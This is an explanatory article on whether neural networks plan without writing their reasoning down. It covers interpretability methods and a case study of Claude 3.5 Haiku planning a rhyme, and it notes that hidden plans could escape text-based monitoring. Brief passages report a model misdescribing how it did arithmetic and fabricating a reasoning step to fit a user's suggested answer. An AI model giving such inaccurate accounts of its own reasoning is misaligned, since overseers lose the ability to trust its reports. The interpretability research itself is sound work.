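# Internal planning in neural networks without written reasoning, and whether it amounts to deliberation

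## What it means to plan without writing anything down

A neural network plans internally when it represents something still to come, such as the last word of a line or a move two turns ahead, and uses that representation to choose its current output, without writing any of the planning out. Researchers have found this in language models and in a chess network. One language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, represented a rhyme word before it wrote the line leading up to that word. The chess network's choice of move depended on representations of later moves. Much of the most detailed evidence comes from models that are small or old by present standards. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, dates from October 2024.

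Internal planning matters in practice because, if a model can hold a plan that never appears in its text, people who monitor the text can miss it. It also raises the philosophical question of whether this kind of computation could ever amount to deliberation.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word, or a special character such as the one that starts a new line. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token enters the network as a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises the list, one layer after another. A final step turns the result into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. One run from input to output is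 called a forward pass. The numbers computed at a given layer and token position are called activations.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Attention consists of many heads, each of which computes how much weight to give every position it can read from, then copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In a language model, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

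A forward pass yields one token. To produce a sentence, the software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, and so on to the end. It is easy to conclude that a language model cannot plan, since whatever it computed while producing one word would be gone by the next. That is a mistake, because attention gives each new pass access to the activations at all the earlier positions. In practice the software stores what attention needs from them, to save computing it afresh. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) describes this store, the key-value cache. For every past token and every layer it holds a key, which governs how strongly later positions attend to that token, and a value, which is the information they receive. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats the cache as the memory of the whole process and writes each step as

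(h_t, o_t) = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

where x_t is the newest token, h_t is the cache after the network has processed it, and o_t is the final activation from which the next token's probabilities follow.

A representation of a target can form at one position and affect words many passes later without being written down. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found a clear instance in Google's Gemma 2 9B. While the model writes the second line of a couplet, two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 keep reading from the end of the first line, where the rhyme information sits. This information has a substantial effect only at certain words, usually towards the end of the second line.

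This arrangement also limits how much planning to expect. New passes add entries to the cache without changing the old ones, so a plan can be revised only at a later position. An attention head in layer 30 can read only what lower layers computed at the earlier position, so if a target emerges near the top of the stack, most layers can't use it at later positions. The contents of the cache, including any unwritten plan, are determined by the text so far and the network's fixed weights, and running the same text again would reproduce them. Chance enters only when the software draws a token from the probabilities, and that token appears in the text.

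### Written plans and unwritten ones

Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when the plan is represented in the model's output, and implicit when it is represented in the hidden activations. A model plans explicitly when it lists the events of a story before telling it, or when it sets out its next steps in a chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write before an answer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) use the term "latent planning" for the implicit kind.

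An explicit plan has a large practical advantage. Once the model has written a step, the next pass can use every layer to process it, and a chain of thought can have as many steps as the model has room to write. An implicit plan has to form within a fixed number of layers. Kambhampati and colleagues, whom Maar and colleagues quote, argue that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning by itself. Maar and colleagues accept that this argument applies to implicit planning, but they reply that models may still manage simpler, heuristic kinds, as people do when they prepare a phrase before saying it. That seems right, at least for simple plans. A fixed number of layers rules out a long search within one pass, but storing a single rhyme word takes much less computation.

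Written reasoning can also differ from the unwritten reasoning behind an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The example also shows that not all unwritten computation is planning, since the sum takes several internal steps but none of them prepares for a later word.

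Whether reflection can be unwritten bears on the old question of when an agent acts on what it genuinely values. People sometimes act on desires they would rather not have, as when an addict wants to resist a craving and fails. *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* sets out, and then criticises, an influential view that a person does what she genuinely values when she acts on a desire she has ratified at a higher level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) surveys related theories, some based on desires about desires and others on judgements of worth or reasoning about one's motives. Reflective endorsement is an agent's acceptance, on reflection, of one of its own motives as a reason to act. The encyclopedia allows that endorsement may be implicit as well as explicit, which seems to leave room for reflection that nobody voices. If reflection can be unwritten,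 something inside a forward pass might qualify; otherwise only written reasoning could, and findings about rhymes and chess moves have little bearing on what a network values.

### A network that chooses moves

Chess offers a simpler setting than language. A policy network maps a game position to a probability for each legal move, much as a language model maps a text to a probability for each token. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. The network has 15 layers and treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens. Every square can attend to every other, because a board has no later tokens to mask. A move's score depends on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The same layers also feed a value head,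 which predicts the outcome of the game (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*).

In normal play, the engine combines the network with a tree search, a separate procedure that explores possible lines of play. Jenner and colleagues left the search out, so any use of future moves had to happen within one forward pass. Each position is a fresh input, and no cache carries a plan from one move to the next.

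### Reading activations and changing them

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories set for saying that a network represents a future word or move. The network's activations must carry information about that word or move, they must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and they must be able to misrepresent it. Tools that only read activations can show that the information is there. To show influence, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output.

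A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to extract a property from activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner give the example of someone who throws block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, that person might recover the word from the ripples, but this would not be evidence that the pond represents the word. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as giving an upper bound on the information a model could be using.

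Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". Finally, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks.

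*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the meaning of such a result depends on the direction of the copying. Copying activations from a working run into a broken one shows which components are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying the other way shows which are necessary for it. If an output requires two components together, restoring only one achieves nothing, while damaging either breaks the output. If the two are redundant, restoring either is enough, and damaging one may have almost no effect because the other takes over. Patching also traces only what differs between the prompts. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will locate the components that distinguish the two people but miss those that make the answer a country, since those behave alike in both runs.

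Patching one place at a time can also miss interactions between components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that single patches can detect these interactions only weakly or, in idealised cases, not at all. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both places together. The problem may be smaller in practice than this suggests. When they directly tested a well-studied pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, though they treat this result as exploratory.

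Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations and leaves the rest in place. To push a couplet from one rhyme to another, Maar and colleagues compute

s = 1.5 × (average activation for lines rhyming with "pain" − average for lines rhyming with "sick")

at the end of the first line, and add s at that one token while the model runs on a new line. After a first line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B favoured closing the second with "every trick"; under steering it favoured "sun and rain". Information at that position can therefore control words that the model has yet to write. It does not follow that the model ordinarily relies on the same direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a trap in patching along a single direction, and steering is open to it too. The direction may combine a part that tracks the concept but has no effect on the output with an unrelated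 part that has an effect but normally lies dormant. Pushing along the two together changes the output by a route the network does not usually take.

Probes and steering both start from a property that the researcher has already chosen. Transcoders let researchers look for what is there. Single neurons are poor units for this purpose because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input by way of a much longer list of units, nearly all of them at zero on any given text:

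z = f(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input, ĥ′ is the reconstruction of its output, f is an activation function, and the entries of z are the features. Hanna and Ameisen found that when Qwen-3 14B is given "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" are active before it writes "an". People name features by reading the texts that activate them most, and the names are imprecise. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The reconstruction is also approximate. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their best transcoder, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's on about half of the test prompts.

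An attribution graph is a diagram of how features causally affect one another on a single prompt. Each arrow's weight is the activation of the source feature times the strength of its connection to the target, and the weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its input. Lindsey and colleagues drew a graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", in which arrows run from Dallas to Texas, and from both Texas and "capital" to Austin.

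The sums work out this neatly because the method holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why a head attended where it did. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Ameisen and colleagues' graph traced the answer "B" to the letter's place in the list but left out how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The graph also describes a stand-in built from transcoders, which may reach the same output by a different route than the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

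Researchers obtained a satisfying graph for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the human work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Graphs therefore provide evidence about one case at a time. To learn how common a mechanism is, researchers use faster methods such as steering, which they can repeat on thousands of texts and many models.

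## How researchers tell a plan from a forecast

A probe can predict a word several tokens before a language model writes it, even if the model has not planned the word. Such a forecast can succeed wherever later words depend in a regular way on earlier ones. Hanna and Ameisen give the examples of a model that always outputs the same token and a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict either model's output a long way ahead, but the model that counts in twos never needs to represent any number beyond the next one.

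In Hanna and Ameisen's next example, a model given "The capital of Texas" might represent "Austin" as soon as it has processed "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. Although the representation would then affect the output, Hanna and Ameisen would not call this backward planning unless the representation also caused the model to write "is". That is unlikely, because "is" comes next whatever the capital is. The model would have looked up a fact early and used it later.

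### Reading later words from activations

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much information a single activation in GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer language model, contains about tokens beyond the next one. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they tried to recover "York" and "City" from the activation at "in". Their best method inserted that activation into a separate run of the same model, at the end of an artificial ten-token prompt trained to extract this information. At the best layer, this method produced the correct later token more than 48% of the time. The separate run also received the intervening tokens, so "New" was part of its input when it predicted "York". A bigram table, which predicts each token from the one before it, scored 20.1% on the token after next.

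The activation therefore held more information than the neighbouring word provides. This information was clearest in the middle layers, whereas information about the immediate next token was clearest in the last one. But the 1,000 test positions all came from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours predictable text. Accuracy on the token after next also rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% when that confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%, as one would expect of a forecast. Moving an activation is a causal intervention, but here it shows what the model can extract with a purpose-built prompt, and gives little evidence of how the original run used that information. Pal and colleagues did not call their finding planning.

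Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, did use the word. They recorded the activations of eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a prompt, before the models had written anything, and trained small probes to predict six attributes of the whole response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
- which multiple-choice option the model would pick after explaining itself
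- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its stance on a statement would match the facts

The probes beat random guessing on all the classification tasks, and their estimates of length and number of steps correlated with the true values. They kept some of this accuracy on datasets they had not been trained on. The models did much worse than the probes when asked to estimate the length of their own responses. The paper defines "response planning" so that any non-trivial success by the probes counts as evidence of it.

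That definition seems too generous. A long maths problem needs more steps, and an obscure medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer, whether or not the model has prepared anything. The models also always chose the most probable next token, so the prompt fully determined each response. A probe could do well just by detecting how hard the question was. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the representations influence what the model then writes.

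Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story, asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal, and kept the cases with the four most common animals. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, a probe on the last token of the prompt reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. They then replaced that token's activations, in all layers at once, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found a plan, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested this way, and in most cases the animal did not change.

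This is good evidence that the readable information mostly did not control the model's output. It does not rule out a plan elsewhere in the prompt, since the researchers patched only one position and the model could still attend to the rest of the story. But the stories show little sign of a plan. In one, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, and "small" and "curious" would fit many other animals.

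*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses the computation that precedes a model's output into a short code, then measures how much information the code shares with each later token. On strings generated from a grammar, most of the shared information was about the next few tokens, while on path-finding tasks it extended further ahead. Even this more sophisticated measure does not distinguish a plan from a forecast, because shared information is a correlation, and the model that counts in twos would show it too.

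### Useful now, or stored for later

Activations might predict later words for two reasons, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call pre-caching and breadcrumbs in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In pre-caching, a model computes something because it is likely to help with a later token, even though it does not help with the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help with later ones too.

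Ordinary training gives a model a reason to pre-cache. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. Write ℓ_j for the loss at position j, and θ_i for the weights as the model uses them at position i. The adjustment then follows the sum

Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i. The terms with j > i change the computation at position i to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues delete the j > i terms and call the result myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but its training never rewards it for storing information there for later use. They call the resulting increase in loss the myopia gap and use it to measure how much pre-caching helps.

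To check that the method works, they built a task that is very hard without pre-caching. At each step n the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 0 or 1, and has to output

y_n = z_n Σ_{i=1}^{10} sin(10x_{n−i}) + (1 − z_n)x_n

The answer is the current number when the switch is off and a sum of ten sines when it is on. A two-layer model can hardly compute that sum all at once, so the efficient solution is to compute each sine when its number arrives and store it. A normally trained model did this even when the switch came on only 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the stored sines were never needed. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

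The result was different on ordinary text, where a small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version given only the current token reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models, though pre-caching mattered more as model size increased to 2.8 billion parameters.

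The size of the gap depends on the data and the architecture. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on children's stories and found a much larger gap, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic models against 2.53 for normal ones. The myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the normal models, so pre-caching must have helped with something beyond simple syntax. Rofin and colleagues also describe a third way a feature can arise where it has no immediate use. A model applies the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at one position, the model may compute it at others too.

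They then looked for a link between pre-caching and readable future tokens in Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they switched it off at one position i and measured the change d_j in the model's prediction of each later token j. The ratio

Q = Σ_{j>i+1} d_j / d_{i+1}

is high when a feature matters mainly for tokens after the next one. If pre-caching made future tokens readable, a decoder trained to predict those tokens should rely on features with a high Q. It tended to rely on features with a low Q. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that look-ahead in language models comes from breadcrumbs and not from implicit planning.

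The first half of that conclusion fits their data, but the second half depends on what counts as planning. The distinction between features that are useful now and features that are useful later is real, but it does not separate plans from forecasts. The "accountant" features in Qwen-3 14B are Hanna and Ameisen's standard example of a plan, yet they help with the next token, "an", so a low Q would be unsurprising. Pre-caching also does not require a target, since the model with the stored sines prepared material for later without representing any target output.

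### Three causal definitions

More recent work defines planning by what a representation does. Hanna and Ameisen and Maar and colleagues each define it with a forward and a backward part. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) requires "future-token encoding" and "precursor influence". All three papers draw on Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

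| | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues | Nainani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the early representation encodes | A specific token or concept | Properties of the goal words, such as their rhyme | One particular later token |
| Its effect on the target | It causes the model to write the target, at least two tokens ahead | It contributes causally to the goal words | Suppressing it removes the token from the output |
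| Its effect on the words before the target | It causes a context that licenses the target | It leads to words that make the goal more likely | Suppressing it changes the next token and at least one token between that and the target |

Researchers use the term "forward planning" in two ways. Maar and colleagues require only that early activations encode something about the goal words, and they add causation only in their definition of "successful" planning. Hanna and Ameisen require causation for forward planning itself. Their usage is safer, because under the weaker definition a good probe could establish forward planning by itself.

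Nainani and colleagues work with features from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the same activations that they take in. To test for future-token encoding, they convert a feature's direction into logits and check whether the later token, the target, is among the highest-scoring. To test for precursor influence, they subtract the feature at an early position, let the model write the text again, and check whether the next token changes, whether anything between that token and the target changes, and whether the target disappears. If a feature encodes the target but affects it only at the last moment, they class it as improvisation. They class a case as "can't say" if the target already appears in the prompt, since the model may be copying it, or if the intervention reduces the output to nonsense.

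### One couplet under all three

Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the model's "rabbit" features at the end of the first line, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

This looks like planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because suppressing "rabbit" also removed "like a starving", which suits an animal. But a change in the earlier words does not prove that they were there to prepare for the rhyme, so their couplet experiments include a stricter comparison. They steer a model towards a new rhyme, then cut the last word from both the steered and unsteered lines and let the model finish each with the steering still on. In this example, they would steer towards "habit" and compare "His hunger was a powerful" with "His hunger was like a starving".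 If "habit" came equally often after both, the steering would have changed the earlier words without fitting them to the rhyme. The Qwen-3 models they tested mostly showed this pattern.

Maar and colleagues treat the goal in a couplet as a family of rhyming words. "Rabbit" and "habit" belong to the same family, so suppressing "rabbit" would have left the goal unchanged, and a proper test would steer the model towards a different sound. To test whether the second line leads up to its rhyme, they delete the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model complete what remains. After "His hunger was like a starving", a model with no rhyme to match might well write "wolf" or "dog". The couplet could then fail the test even if the "rabbit" features had caused the model to write "starving".

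Maar and colleagues generate 1,000 couplets for each rhyme family and test whether the right rhyme returns more often than chance, so a single failure would not settle much. The right rhyme can also appear without a plan. A first line that ends in "king" may lead to a second line about royalty, which favours "ring". Steering helps with this problem because it changes the rhyme but not the first line, and the researchers can check whether the wording changes to suit the new rhyme.

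Under Nainani and colleagues' definition, whether the features count as a plan depends on which word the model is about to write. The line begins "His hunger was" with or without the suppression, so while the model predicts "His", the suppression does not change the next token, and the first of the three required changes is missing. While it predicts "like", all three are present: "like" becomes "a", the words after it differ, and "rabbit" disappears. The same features at the same position therefore count as a plan during one prediction and not during another, which is awkward if a model can hold a plan before it affects the next word. The definition also requires an intermediate change, but no words come between "an" and "accountant". Taken literally, it excludes the example that Hanna and Ameisen treat as the simplest case of planning.

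The definitions also differ on whether a rhyme stored as a sound counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues would count it, and Hanna and Ameisen might, since they allow the target to be a concept, but a search for one particular later token could miss it. When Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, it ended its second line with "habit". They called this improvisation because the features for that word mattered only at the last step, but they also found that the model used features for speech sounds. Their result is good evidence against an early plan for the word "habit", but weaker evidence against one for the rhyme.

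### What the definitions leave out

None of the three definitions requires a model to represent more than one option, or to compare the options if it represents several. In the "accountant" example, the description points to a single word, and the model only needs to represent that word early enough to choose the right article. Nainani and colleagues found two competing targets in the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has no instruction tuning, when it wrote code for the tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on). One set of features pointed to a "2" that belongs in the correct formula, and another pointed to a minus sign that belongs in a wrong one. The model wrote the wrong formula. Both sets count as plans under the definitions, whether or not anything in the network assessed which target was better.

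A plan also doesn't have to meet any standard of quality. Maar and colleagues call planning successful when the goal words appear and the preceding words make them more likely, so a dull or senseless line could pass if it led up to its rhyme. A model can satisfy any of these definitions without representing what would make one ending better than another.

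## How Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the line

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end with the right sound and still make sense. A language model could improvise, writing a plausible line and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to work that way. They thought they would find separate features for rhyme and meaning that acted just before the last word and together favoured "rabbit".

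Anthropic's researchers found that features for "rabbit" were active before the model had written any of the line. Anthropic describes this as a surprise, because the team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. In an online discussion of Anthropic's summary, a team member gave a milder account, saying that they had several hypotheses and that planning was not obviously the best of them. On either account, the researchers were not hoping to find a plan, so they were somewhat less likely to read one into the data.

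### From a sound to a word

The prompt was "A rhyming couplet:", the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a line break. The model wrote the second line by taking the most probable token at each step. Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph backwards from "rabbit" to find out where the word came from. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, in which a feature in one layer can contribute directly to the reconstructed output of every later layer.

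The relevant part of the graph starts at "it", the last word of the first line. Features there activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et", which activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". Other groups of features promote parts of the sound, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab". The features for the two candidate words are active at the line break, six words before the rhyme. After the model writes "starving", the candidate features feed into features that promote "rabbit" as the output.

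The candidate features are ordinary word features, not ones specialized for planning. The one for "green", which the researchers used in later experiments, responds to that word in many kinds of text, even when it is misspelled. Hanna and Ameisen noticed the same about the "accountant" features in Qwen-3. The "rabbit" features look like a plan because they are active where the text has not mentioned a rabbit, and because they influence words the model writes later.

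Haiku often seems to store information on line breaks and punctuation. For example, features for harmful requests often become active on the line break after a user's harmful request.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that their transcoder may have lacked features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. They also selected the couplet as an example, and their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. They present their case studies as existence proofs and call them "undoubtedly a biased sample". The couplet can therefore show that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but it is little evidence of how often the model does so.

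The graph may also leave out steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this type of transcoder on a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, and found that it could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step effects that gave the same output. The paper also offers preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. The couplet graph does contain a chain of several steps, so the transcoder hasn't reduced everything to one-step effects, but the graph may still omit other steps between the sound and the word.

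### Taking "rabbit" away

The graph describes a replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit". They also suppressed features for the rhyme sound and injected other sounds and words. These changes at the line break strongly affected the probability of the last word, many tokens later.

The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to suit the results. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because their procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that features below that layer respond as the graph predicts. The original model can depart from the prediction only above that layer, so the researchers give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

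In their next experiment, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added the "green" feature, which they had found in a separate poem. They did this at each token in turn and measured the probability that the model would predict a different last word. Steering had an effect only at the line break. This makes it less likely that suppressing "rabbit" in the earlier experiment simply made the word unavailable and left the model to improvise the next best rhyme.

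Steering right before the last word did nothing, though that should have been the most effective place to steer if the features worked just by forbidding one word and promoting another. This is good evidence that, in this poem, the model relied on the line break to choose its ending. Steering at the last position may have failed because Haiku has separate features there for saying "rabbit", and a feature for the concept can't replace them so late in the line.

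Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that the location experiment used a single poem, and that Lindsey and colleagues reported neither the strength of the steering nor a baseline probability. The missing baseline isn't a serious problem, since the ineffective positions provide a comparison, but the unreported strength matters more. In another of their experiments, Lindsey and colleagues had to set features for synonyms to six times their usual activation before Haiku gave a synonym instead of an antonym. They also usually suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is a stronger intervention than switching it off. Strong steering can show that the line break can control the ending, but it is weaker evidence of how much control the line break has without steering.

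Steering at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in the small open models Jacopin tested, so the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku may not extend to other models.

### Writing towards the word

To check whether the early choice of rhyme also shaped the rest of the line, Lindsey and colleagues built a second attribution graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. In this graph, the same "rabbit" features activate features that typically respond just before phrases such as "like a", and these comparison features promote "like". On this account, the model wrote a comparison because it was a plausible way to reach the word "rabbit".

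In the "accountant" example, the target word determined only the article before it, but in the couplet it seems to affect the construction of the whole line. Lindsey and colleagues also describe Haiku working backwards in written reasoning, when it made up a step to fit an answer the user had suggested.

To test how their interventions affected the whole line, Lindsey and colleagues repeated them and had the model rewrite its second line, using 500 samples per experiment to estimate the probability of each ending. The model changed the sentence structure to suit the new ending. They report that when they injected "green" into the carrot couplet, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed.

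They then took a random sample of 25 poems and injected "rabbit" and "green" into them. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once in every poem, that makes 35 lines out of 50. The researchers printed four poems as examples of success:

| First line | Second line with "rabbit" injected | Second line with "green" injected |
|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light, | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
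| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| Boxes of books, a reader's delight, | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. |
| There once was a bot named Claude, | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

Three of the four "rabbit" lines use "like a", as the original couplet does, while three of the four "green" lines end with a pair of adjectives, such as "wet and green". The model adapted the grammar to the target, since "like a" needs a noun after it and "wet and" needs another adjective. It also chose content to match, such as the hopping pages. Four selected poems can't show how regularly this happens, but the pattern is consistent with the target shaping the words before it.

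Some of the lines are poor. One associates rabbits with chatting, and "helpful and green" is an odd way to describe a bot. The injected word controls how the line ends, but the model doesn't always write a sensible line leading up to it. One line counted as a success ends with "hare" instead of "rabbit". The two words are close in meaning but sound quite different, which suggests that the injected feature represents the animal at least as much as the word. The 70% may also include other near-synonyms.

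In the injection test, the researchers supplied a target word, and the model usually wrote towards it. This shows that the model can use a target at the line break in many different poems. The evidence that it also puts one there by itself comes from the search for planned words, in which the researchers found planned-word features in half of the poems.

The evidence that Haiku holds a future target word is stronger than the evidence that it shapes the whole line around that word. Lindsey and colleagues traced a path from the rhyme sound to the target, showed that the target affects the final word, and found a specific position where steering works. The evidence for shaping is the graph for "like" and the rewritten lines that suit their new endings. Lindsey and colleagues did not report the stricter comparison that Hanna and Ameisen later used on Qwen-3's couplets, which would be worth running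 on Haiku too.

### Checking a closed model

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments on the same system, because both Haiku's weights and the transcoder are private. Lindsey and colleagues published interactive graphs, which others can inspect but not test on the model. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, considers the result a single-lab observation until researchers reproduce it on independently trained models with independently built tools. Maar and colleagues describe the study as qualitative. Both descriptions seem fair. Work on open models can show whether the mechanism is common, but a failure to find it there would not show that Haiku lacks it.

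Anthropic researchers have since tested Haiku with a different tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). They trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description, which let them change an activation by editing its description. In the description of the activation at the couplet's line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then replaced the original activation with one rebuilt from the edited description.

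Haiku consistently ended its line with "mouse", as long as the replacement was made at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The same replacement did not change the rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6, a later model.

The Haiku result supports the original finding because it doesn't depend on a transcoder's features or on attribution graphs. But the researchers say "consistently" without giving a success rate for Haiku. Their edit also changed the topic from carrots to cheese, so the new activation could have favoured "mouse" partly by suggesting a poem about cheese. The two teams also share several members, so this is more a check by a second method than an independent replication.

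### What the two candidates show

Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, so the model had more than one possible ending available before it began the line. Both words suit the first line, since rabbits eat carrots and someone who "had to grab it" sounds compulsive. When Nainani and colleagues studied the same prompt in Gemma-2-2B, they found that features for compulsion helped to produce "habit". When researchers suppressed "rabbit" in Haiku, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit", which fits the idea that "habit" was a usable alternative from the start.

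Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as "considering multiple alternatives", but they also say, more cautiously, that it appears to hold alternative plans in parallel, which is closer to the evidence. Two features can be active together without anything in the network comparing them. Each word's feature might be activated according to how well the word fits the sound and the meaning, with the more active feature having more influence on what the model writes. The model could then write "rabbit" without any feature representing that it was the better choice.

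The published account does not identify a feature that responds to the difference between the candidates, or show the network rating either of them on anything beyond fit with the rhyme and the sense, such as whether the line would be original or funny. This is only weak evidence that no such comparison took place, because the transcoder captures only part of the computation. If cross-layer transcoders tend to flatten chains of steps, they might also hide an intermediate step such as a comparison between the candidates.

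It is also unclear when the model settled on "rabbit". The model can still use both candidates from the line break as it writes, but each new word changes which ending is plausible. Either word could still work after "His hunger was", but after "like a starving", an animal is a natural ending and "habit" is a strange one. The words the model had already written may therefore have partly determined its choice.

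One late-layer feature does lower the probability of "rabbit" just before the model writes it at the end of the line. The feature also raises the probability of "ra" and "bit", which are pieces of the same word, so it does not seem to favour another ending, as a second thought would. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar feature for "Austin" in a prompt about the capital of Texas. They suspect that such features regulate how confident the model is in its output, but are unsure of their exact role.

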